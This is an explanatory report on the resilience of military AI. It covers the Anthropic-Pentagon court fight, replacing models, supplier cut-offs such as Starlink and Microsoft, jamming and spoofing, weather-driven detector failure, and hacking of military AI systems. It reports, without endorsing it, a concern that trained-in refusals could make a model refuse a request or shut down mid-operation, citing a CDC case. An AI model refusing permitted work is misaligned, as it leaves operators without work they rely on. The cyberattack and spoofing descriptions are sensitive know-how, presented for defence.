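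Two courts then reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and could not state a reason to expect sabotage. She wrote that the law behind the designation covers covert subversion by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also noted that the Pentagon could still buy from whomever it liked.

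On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to exclude a company that would not lift its limits.

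The judges were partly worried about different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic could or would sabotage a model. The failure Katsas described does not require sabotage, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request, as happened at the CDC. At a hearing in May he had said that the concern would remain that the model was "still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable. The Pentagon could answer that a company that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to train its models to refuse requests, but it would have to test the models to find out whether they do.

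On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

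### Why replacing a model takes months

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, which quotes a source close to Palantir calling it "simple". The harder part is adapting everything that people have connected to the old model.

To replace a withdrawn model, engineers first have to find each place where other software calls it, then make the new model return answers in a form that software can use. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, according to Fine Day Radio. Some contractors had used Claude to write code that was already in their products. Their trade associations told the court that they had no clear guidance on whether such products were still allowed.

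The new model also needs security approval before it can handle secret material. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on classified systems takes months. The head of one contractor, quoted by Circlo, estimated that certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. Maven switched in about six months at most, but it had the Pentagon's full attention, and OpenAI had signed a deal for classified use within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. A smaller programme might well wait longer.

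When a supplier withdraws its model or service, staff rebuild their workflows. Developers lost custom AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps) they had built to sort large amounts of data. In some offices, staff went back to doing the analysis by hand in Excel.

The last difficulty is that each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. People who have used Claude for months know which answers to check twice, and Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones. More errors could then get through even if the replacement is better. Suppose the old model makes ten errors in 200 summaries and experienced staff catch eight, so two reach the commander. The new model makes only six, but until staff learn where to look they catch just two, so four reach the commander.

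Kahn says Claude sat "on top" of other software and had no connection to weapons, so its sudden loss would have slowed the reading and summarising of intelligence but would not have stopped anyone from firing. But the official phase-out alone was nearly five times as long as the air campaign against Iran. A force that lost its only approved model on the first day of such a war would probably fight the whole war without a replacement.

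### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier that runs the servers can act much faster. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, largely on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

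Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data and had relied on the press reports and its own business records, such as how much storage the unit was using. Even a cloud company with full control of its servers may therefore learn what a military customer is doing from press reports. On a closed network, it would not have the storage records either.

The unit had some warning. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The archive reportedly held as much as 8,000 terabytes. Copying that much takes a little over a week at 100 gigabits a second and about 74 days at 10 gigabits a second, so a customer with a 10-gigabit connection and a month's notice would have lost most of it.

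An Israeli official said the decision would not damage military operations. No public evidence contradicts this, though an army would have little reason to admit such damage. Microsoft also kept supplying other services to the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The withdrawal was narrow and came late, and the customer was rich and could turn to another cloud company, a combination few armies could count on.

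### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine has no comparable alternative to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Brigades use it to stream drone video and to reach Delta, a battlefield map whose cloud components Ukraine keeps abroad. An enemy can jam the links, and SpaceX can cut them off by accident or by choice.

On 24 July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's own software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and crews flew missions without sharing video. Cloud AI tools that mark vehicles in drone video cannot work without that feed. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's system collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that running a battle through cloud services was a huge risk.

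Musk has also decided where the service works. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Reuters later reported that he also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive that September, and that troops there lost contact with each other. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. In early 2023 the company limited the use of Starlink for controlling drones, saying the service was never meant for that.

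Ukraine has also benefited from a supplier's ability to cut off service. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX began blocking terminals in the country that were not on an approved list. This cut off Russian units using smuggled terminals, but also some Ukrainian units that had not registered theirs in time.

### Keeping a replacement ready

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", arguing that the leading company changes from month to month, so any single choice may soon fall behind. The Pentagon now buys several models. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he was defending his own decision.

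The dependence may already have been easing when the dispute peaked. In the last week of February, xAI became the second company approved for classified use. But approval did not make its model a full substitute. Earlier that month, an official had told Axios that other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

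Two suppliers may also object to the same thing at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of Anthropic's expulsion that he shared its limits on military use, and OpenAI soon added surveillance limits to its own Pentagon deal after a public backlash. If both companies' models run on one contractor's platform, a failure there would cut off both. A second model is most useful if its supplier sets different terms and it runs on a different platform. Staff need to use it regularly, perhaps one day a week, so that they already know its usual errors when they have to rely on it.

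Keeping its own copy of a model protects a force from a sudden switch-off. The Pentagon had roughly this arrangement with Claude, which would have kept running on its closed network whatever Anthropic wanted. A customer in that position may still lack the legal right to keep using the copy, so the contract should grant it. Alternatively, a company could leave the files with a third party, which would release them if the company failed or withdrew. Either way, the copy stays as it was on the day of delivery. It has no information about later events unless staff supply it, and the force may be unable to correct a flaw without the maker's help. Companies will also charge heavily, if they agree at all, because a leaked copy could destroy much of the model's commercial value.

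A cheaper protection is an exit clause, which can oblige a supplier to give notice, keep the service running during the notice period, and return data in a form that other software can read. The notice period must be longer than the time needed to replace the service, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that six months is too short for a model that many systems use. The customer also needs a way to enforce the clause. The US government can threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act, but the Ukrainian government has no such power over SpaceX.

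Suppliers have little control over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A supplier cannot recall the files or suspend an account, although a licence may still restrict some uses. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and they come from Chinese companies. The Pentagon is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with targeting, so it would probably have to accept an American open-weight model that is further behind.

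Even a six-month lag would be a modest drawback in a fallback model. A staff with a six-month-old model already installed and approved would be much better off than one waiting six months for the newest. Good integration may also matter more than the model's age. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government systems' lack of AI agents and of connections to other software, such as email. To run an open-weight model, the force would need its own servers and engineers, and would have to pay for both in peacetime.

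These measures don't help when a supplier withdraws a satellite service, because the customer cannot run the service without the supplier's satellites. Ukraine's main alternative to Starlink is OneWeb, a smaller European-owned network. In April 2025, OneWeb had fewer than 1,000 terminals in the country, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink.

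## What happens when communications and data are cut off?

SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal, and so can an enemy with a strong enough jammer. Planners call communications "denied" when links are jammed, intermittent, slow or absent. A military AI system can also lose useful data while its links are working, because a change in weather or terrain can make incoming images look unlike any in its training data. The system then keeps running but makes more mistakes.

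### Drowning out a radio

A receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. A jammer adds noise on that frequency to drown out the signal. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", interviewed in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), compared jamming to playing a louder speaker over a song.

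A drone's control link tends to fail just before the drone arrives, because by then it is usually much closer to the jammer than to its pilot. In open air, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot and a jammer transmit equally strongly from opposite ends of a 10-kilometre line, a drone halfway along receives both signals at the same strength. When it is 9 kilometres from the pilot and one from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger. Hills and buildings also often block the drone's clear line to the pilot as it dives towards the ground.

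Radios can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies many times a second. If the enemy cannot predict which of 50 channels comes next, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, and each gets a fiftieth. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes how small attack drones moved from two main bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, to anywhere between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz. The jammers along the front do not cover that whole range.

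### False positions

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. The satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025). The signal from a one-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away, with nothing in between, would be more than ten thousand times stronger.

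An attacker can also send false signals, which is called spoofing. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite, at 300 metres for every millionth of a second. With four such distances, it can calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the correct time. A spoofer imitates the satellites with slightly altered delays, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that looks normal. If that position is 300 metres east of a drone's true location, the autopilot steers west to correct the error and misses by 300 metres. A wrong time also does harm, because many radios need the correct time to switch frequencies together and databases use it to put records in order.

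Iran captured an American surveillance drone in 2011. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) attributes the capture to spoofing, though American officials blamed a malfunction.

| | Radio link jammed | Satellite navigation jammed | Satellite navigation spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled drone | Pilot loses control | Little effect if the pilot steers by the video | Little effect if the pilot steers by the video |
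| On-board AI | Keeps flying on its last orders | Must navigate by camera or motion sensors | May fly to the wrong place |
| Cloud system | Receives no new data and cannot send answers | Reports arrive without positions | Map shows units in the wrong places |

A drone that loses its signals does what its makers programmed it to do. Small drones typically hover, land or try to fly home, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), and flying home may fail if satellite navigation is jammed too. An enemy can exploit a predictable response. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, so Secret's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel.

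Users of a cloud system may not notice at once that communications or data have been cut off, because the servers still work and the map still shows every unit at its last reported position. Unless the software marks those positions as old, a staff officer may plan an attack around them. Long-distance remote control is also vulnerable to lost connections. According to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026), in April 2026 Ukraine began scaling up interceptor drones that a pilot can fly from Kyiv or even abroad, but by October Starlink disruptions were threatening its progress against jet-powered drones.

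### How many drones get through?

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian attack drone team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of sorties hit their target and that enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jammers the team had not been warned about accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. These figures understate the effect of jamming, because the team often did not fly when it knew jammers were on. If the missions it had to decline for any reason, including weather and faults, are counted, the success rate was between 20 and 30%.

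On-board guidance seems to raise hit rates a great deal. CSIS reports an increase from 10–20% to 70–80%, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. A brigade that tried modules from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law reported a rise from 20% to 80%, according to preliminary data cited in DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The firm's TFL-1 module hit the target in all of its first ten trial launches, but another brigade reported a hit rate of only about 50% in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

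| Drones | Hit rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | 43% | Jajcay's records of one team |
| Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | CSIS interviews |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS interviews |
| With TFL-1, in trials | 10 of 10 | UAS Vision |
| With TFL-1, in combat | About 10 of 20 | UAS Vision, one brigade |

These samples are too small to establish the true hit rate. Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate as low as 69%, and ten out of 20 with anything from about 27% to 73%. Some interviewees also sell the modules, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, and CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a hit. Jajcay's records allow a rough check. If on-board guidance had turned every sortie lost to enemy jamming into a hit, his team's rate would have risen from 43% to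 74%, which is within the CSIS range. This is a best case, because the module cannot help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found the target.

### Cables, cameras and maps

A drone can avoid radio by unrolling a glass fibre behind it. Russian forces were using fibre-optic attack drones by March 2024, and the Ukrainians copied them within a week. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones the Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Molloy gives their typical range as 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and cites later reports of 40 to 50. The pilot keeps a clear picture down to the ground, even inside buildings, and can break off the attack at any moment.

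Fibre-optic drones carry a heavy spool of cable, and the fibre snags. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to fly so slowly to protect their cables that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it bought its spools from China, as Russia did. Using fibre to escape jamming therefore makes an army more exposed to export controls.

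On-board guidance needs no cable. Once the pilot has picked a target, the module compares each new video frame with the last to keep the target in the centre of the picture. According to CSIS, the range at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in ideal conditions. The tracker can switch to a similar-looking object. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

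*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. The technology spread through short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026, which have been hitting supply convoys since the spring. Yet the National Guard has moved most of its drones to cables despite their drawbacks, so at least some units apparently do not trust AI guidance alone.

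For longer flights, a drone can find its way by camera. It estimates its movement from how the ground passes beneath it, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone is a kilometre off after 100 kilometres. The computer corrects this by comparing the camera picture with stored satellite images and resetting the drone's estimated position when it finds a match. Russian specialists claim that the Tyuvik drone uses stored maps and image recognition. Matching works poorly over water, in fog, and where snow or shelling has changed the ground since the satellite images were taken.

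Better antennas can also keep satellite navigation working despite jamming. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals so that noise from a jammer's direction cancels out, and each extra element lets it cancel noise from one more direction. Russia has gone from four elements on its guided bombs to 12, and Ukrainian intelligence reports mass production of a version with 16. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes how journalists at Texty.org.ua tested the effect by counting craters on satellite pictures. In one area in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside open fields, 1.3 times as many as random bombing would produce. In another area in mid-2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. The journalists did not know the pilots' targets, and the two areas differ, but the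 change is large. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jamming was improving.

### What a drone cannot know on its own

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said that one set of jammers now blocks satellite navigation over the city and another blocks radio control, so the drones were choosing targets with their own guidance systems. He wrote that they therefore struck essentially "anywhere". They hit apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy, and killed nine people, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Beskrestnov inferred the cause from the pattern of strikes. If he is right, jamming protected particular targets but sent some of the drones into others.

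A drone without a link cannot receive word that its target has left, that friendly soldiers have reached the crossroads, or that a commander has called off the attack. Its information about the target also goes out of date quickly. After ten minutes, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A drone that recognises vehicles at one kilometre has little chance of finding that truck again and a fair chance of finding a different one. On-board guidance works well in the last few hundred metres largely because the pilot's information is only seconds old.

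If the drone cannot report what it hit, headquarters staff may also send a second drone to a wrecked vehicle or wrongly count an intact one as destroyed.

### When the data no longer fits

Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a change in the incoming data. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven's first algorithm had reached about 80% a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East in 2017. However, it only had to identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. None of these figures for Maven describes the models it runs now.

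Newer detectors showed the same weakness in tests. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five models on 12,424 street scenes from clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell by up to 62.9%, with the worst result at night. The bad-weather scenes came from a separate collection, so different streets and cameras probably caused some of the drop.

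*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to the same videos of drones to isolate the effect of visibility. The detector's score fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss at the lighter levels. The fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where the drone usually was, which may exaggerate the numbers. Still, the steep early drop suggests that a system that passes tests on a clear day could fail in ordinary mist.

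An enemy can wait to attack until bad weather limits drones. In November 2025, Russian vehicles advanced on Pokrovsk in dense fog that had hampered Ukrainian drones for days. Molloy judges that drones would normally have wiped out the column.

### Why confidence scores mislead

A detector gives each object it finds a score between 0 and 1, and the software usually hides anything below a set threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, objects that score 0.8 are correctly labeled about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that scores often become miscalibrated when conditions change, and that they can be either too high or too low.

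If a detector's scores fall, objects disappear from the operator's screen. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), artificial snow raised the share of drones that detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while the false alarm rate barely changed. To the operator, the screen looks the same as it would if fewer drones were present.

Scores can also stay high when the answer is wrong, because many models only compare the categories they were trained on. Suppose a model's raw evidence is 6 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". The usual formula raises *e* to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, which gives "tank" a score of 0.98. If poor visibility halves the evidence to 3, 1 and 0.5, "tank" still scores 0.82. If the object is a snow-covered haystack, the model has no category for it, and the score measures only how much more it resembles a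 tank than a truck or a bus.

Engineers can recalibrate the scores, but they need labelled examples from the new conditions to do it properly. Even then, the model may be no better at its task. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study of foggy streets in which recalibrated scores better matched how often the detector was right, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that standard recalibration became inadequate as data grew less like the training set. Combining several separately trained models worked better, but five models need about five times the computing power, which is hard to provide on a drone.

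A staff could, for example, check the AI's accuracy itself by having an analyst review 100 random pictures a day, including ones in which the AI found nothing. If the AI normally misses one vehicle in ten and starts missing three in ten, a sample containing 100 vehicles will make the change obvious.

### Retraining in the field

The lasting remedy is to retrain the model on images from the new conditions. Soldiers collect the images, people who can recognise the equipment label them, and engineers continue the old model's training on them. The engineers then test the updated model on images it has not seen, from both the new conditions and the old, before sending it to units. Each unit should keep the previous version in case the new one performs worse.

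Retraining an existing model takes far less data than training one from scratch. Maven's original training set had four million or more labelled images, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies start from publicly available models and retrain small ones on small battlefield datasets. If a unit collected 2,000 pictures with five objects in each, labelling them at ten seconds an object would take about 28 hours, or one long day for three people.

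Labels are useful only if they are correct, and in combat nobody may ever confirm whether a shape under the trees was a tank. The model can label its own pictures, with only the high-scoring answers kept for retraining, but if those scores are wrong, retraining reinforces the errors.

Engineers can avoid most of the labelling for fog or snow by adding artificial weather to pictures that already have labels. Birkental and colleagues improved their detector at every fog level this way, but the detector still failed in the thickest fog, and its accuracy in clear air fell by 9.1%. A force that expects the fog to lift might keep both the original model and the fog-trained one and switch between them.

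Sending the pictures to an engineer can take longer than labelling them.

| What has to travel | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 0.1 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pictures | 4 GB | 9 hours | 3.7 days |
| Smallest YOLO11 vision model | 5 MB | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Language model with 70 billion numbers, compressed to 4 bits each | 35 GB | 3.2 days | 32 days |

A small vision model can be sent to the front over a poor link, but the pictures needed to improve it may have to be carried by car. A unit with its own server can retrain the model nearby and send out only the finished version. For a large language model, engineers can send a small file of adjustments without replacing the original, or update the documents it uses.

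### Designing for lost links

A command post that expects to lose its links needs its own copies of the model, the maps and the latest records. Local copies of maps and small vision models need little hardware, but a local language model will usually have to be smaller than the one in the data centre.

While the link is down, the software stores outgoing messages in a queue. Suppose a command post produces ten position reports a second, each 200 bytes long, and loses its link for six hours. By then, 216,000 reports are waiting. Over a link of 0.1 megabits a second that must also carry new reports, the queue takes more than an hour to clear. If the reports cover 500 vehicles and the software first sends only the newest for each, those take eight seconds to send, and the full history can follow later.

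While the link is down, headquarters and the command post both keep changing their records. A cloud database that has lost most of its copies can keep its records consistent by refusing changes. But a command post can't stop work during a battle, so the software needs a rule for reconciling each kind of record once the link returns.

For a vehicle's position, the newest report can replace the older one, provided the clocks agree, which they may not after spoofing. The same rule is dangerous for ammunition. Suppose a depot holds 100 shells. One unit takes 30 and records that 70 remain, while another, cut off from the first, takes 20 and records 80. If the newer record replaces the older one, the ledger shows 70 or 80 shells, but the depot has 50. The software should instead store each withdrawal and add them up. If one record lists a building as a target and another lists it as a hospital,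 the software should block the strike until a person resolves the conflict.

If two units lose contact but can see the same target, both may fire at it, or each may leave it to the other. Commanders can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which unit is responsible for which area when the link fails, since no rule applied after launch can recall a missile.

Data also needs an expiry time, after which the software fades it on the map or stops proposing attacks based on it. The right time depends on how fast the object moves and how large an error the weapon can tolerate. If a drone can find its target within 500 metres of the expected place, the position of a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour expires after 30 seconds, and that of soldiers walking at 5 kilometres an hour after six minutes. A bridge can stay on the map for months, but the record of who is guarding it must expire sooner.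 Short expiry times keep staff from trusting old data, but in a long outage they also leave the map nearly empty, so the software should let an officer see expired reports with their age.

The US Army tried part of this design when it cut a rocket artillery company off from its headquarters. The result supports keeping data and computing close to the unit, but reconnection needs a separate test. The Army would have to keep a company cut off until its records and those of headquarters disagreed, then count the conflicts and time how long the staff took to settle them.

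## How can military AI systems be hacked?

Any link that brings data to a military AI system can also let in an intruder, who may never need to understand the model. For example, an intruder who can edit a list of targets does not need to fool the model that produced it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) concludes that an enemy is most likely to harm military AI by breaking into the computers that hold its data, software or results. Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise finds that such break-ins are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic papers.

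### Ways in

A stolen account lets an intruder pass as an ordinary user. If one in a thousand of Maven's roughly 100,000 users typed a password into a fake login page, the attacker would have about a hundred passwords. The secret-level network also requires a hardware token, so a password alone should not be enough to log in.

Attackers can also get in through software libraries, because AI programs are built on free code from many authors. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. According to Smith and Ingram, the standard installer gave the fake priority over the real one, and the fake then copied user names and files from the computers it was installed on.

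Updates can spread an attack even further because customers trust them. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid code in an update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke into only a small fraction of them.

Maintenance equipment can carry malicious code past a network's defences, since a technician may plug the same laptop into dozens of vehicles. Captured equipment can also give attackers a way in. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service said that Russian hackers had tried to get into the army's battle-management systems using tablets captured at the front.

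Attackers can also get into military networks through weaknesses in a building's physical security. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons in realistic conditions, describes nine physical security tests. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that gave them a way into the networks.

An attacker can get in even through a sensor, because a radio or radar receiver has to process whatever signal arrives. DOT&E found that fairly simple radio attacks caused critical mission disruptions during its assessments in fiscal year 2023.

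### From entry to effect

The first computer an intruder breaks into is rarely the target. The intruder usually then installs software that survives a restart, explores the network, steals an administrator's login and moves from machine to machine. This can take hours or, as with Volt Typhoon in American infrastructure, years.

In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers cut off tens of thousands of modems at once on a network run by the satellite company Viasat. By the company's account, they entered through a badly configured device for remote logins and reached the network that engineers used to manage customers' modems. From there, they sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Ukraine's army was among the customers. A Ukrainian official first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army had mainly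 used other links.

What happens next depends on whether the intruder wants to stop the system, alter its data or steal its model.

| Aim | What the intruder does | What staff may notice | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Deletes files, locks accounts or overloads servers | Blank or very slow screens | Reinstalling from clean copies |
| Alter its data | Changes positions, labels or settings | Results that disagree with another source | Finding the last good copy and rechecking decisions made since |
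| Steal the model | Copies the file out | Unusual outgoing traffic, or nothing | Replacing the model, since nobody can recall the copy |

Altering a setting can do as much harm as altering the model. Suppose a detector finds 100 vehicles and gives 30 of them confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If an intruder raises the display threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, those 30 disappear from the analyst's screen. Checking the model file would not reveal the change, so staff would also have to check the settings or compare the screen with the original video.

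### What the Pentagon's testers found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on major weapons in development. In nearly all of them, testers found flaws that could have wrecked a mission. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several programmes had never changed their commercial software's default passwords, which anyone can look up online.

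The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted the system it was attacking, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. One warning display was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it. Known flaws were not always fixed either, and one programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found.

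These weapons were still in development, so their makers could have fixed the flaws before soldiers used them. But the tests were less demanding than a real attack. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and in one the testers had only 41 hours.

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy attack, including cyberattacks and other threats such as missiles. Six could, four could not and two could only partly, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The pass rate was 50%, up from 30% (40 of 132 systems) over the previous nine years, but with only 12 systems the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

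DOT&E also took part in more than 70 cyber assessments that year. It reports that red teams, which simulate enemy hackers, are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Better defences probably explain part of this, but DOT&E also says the red teams need more resources, which may explain some of their difficulty. Testers were not allowed on some networks.

The same report warns that shared cloud systems can concentrate the cyber risks of several missions in one infrastructure. A break-in there could affect all of those missions, as it could in Maven.

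### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

An internal US Army memo of 5 September 2025 gives the clearest public account of security gaps in a new command system. It covered an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms as partners.

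The memo, signed by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, states, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," as quoted by Stone. It adds that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. An intruder with one ordinary account might therefore have read almost anything without leaving a record. The memo told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes a further complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

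Anduril told Reuters that the memo described "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's reply does not cover the flaws the memo described in other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to rank and mitigate the problems (Collins, 2025). He reportedly added that one application still needed work.

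The memo describes a prototype a few months into development, and security reviews are meant to find such flaws early. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army's security teams now scan new software continuously, and that every application goes through code scans and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

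In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, again with Palantir, to lead work on NGC2's common data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Army now calls the system ready to scale. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". Delay does carry risk, since units would have to keep using older systems with flaws of their own. But the public evidence that NGC2 is now secure comes from the Army and its contractors, who have an interest in its success.

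### What AI has changed

In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, said that three decades of postponed maintenance had put them in "potential peril". In DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), he explained that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but AI lets attackers chain minor ones together. Hackers were already doing this before 2018, when GAO described it, but it took skill and patience. A system with 100 minor flaws has 970,200 possible sequences of three. Nearly all are useless to an attacker, but software can try far more of them than a human team could.

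Stanton also said that zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has had time to fix them, had multiplied "by a factor of ten". He gave no starting date, total or source, so he may have meant flaws that researchers had found, that attackers had used or that were in the Pentagon's own software. Google counted 98 zero-days that attackers used in 2023 and 75 in 2024, so a tenfold rise on that measure would have to be very recent. If he meant discoveries, the rise would come from people finding flaws that were already there, not from software becoming ten times worse. Makers can repair the flaws they learn of before attackers do.

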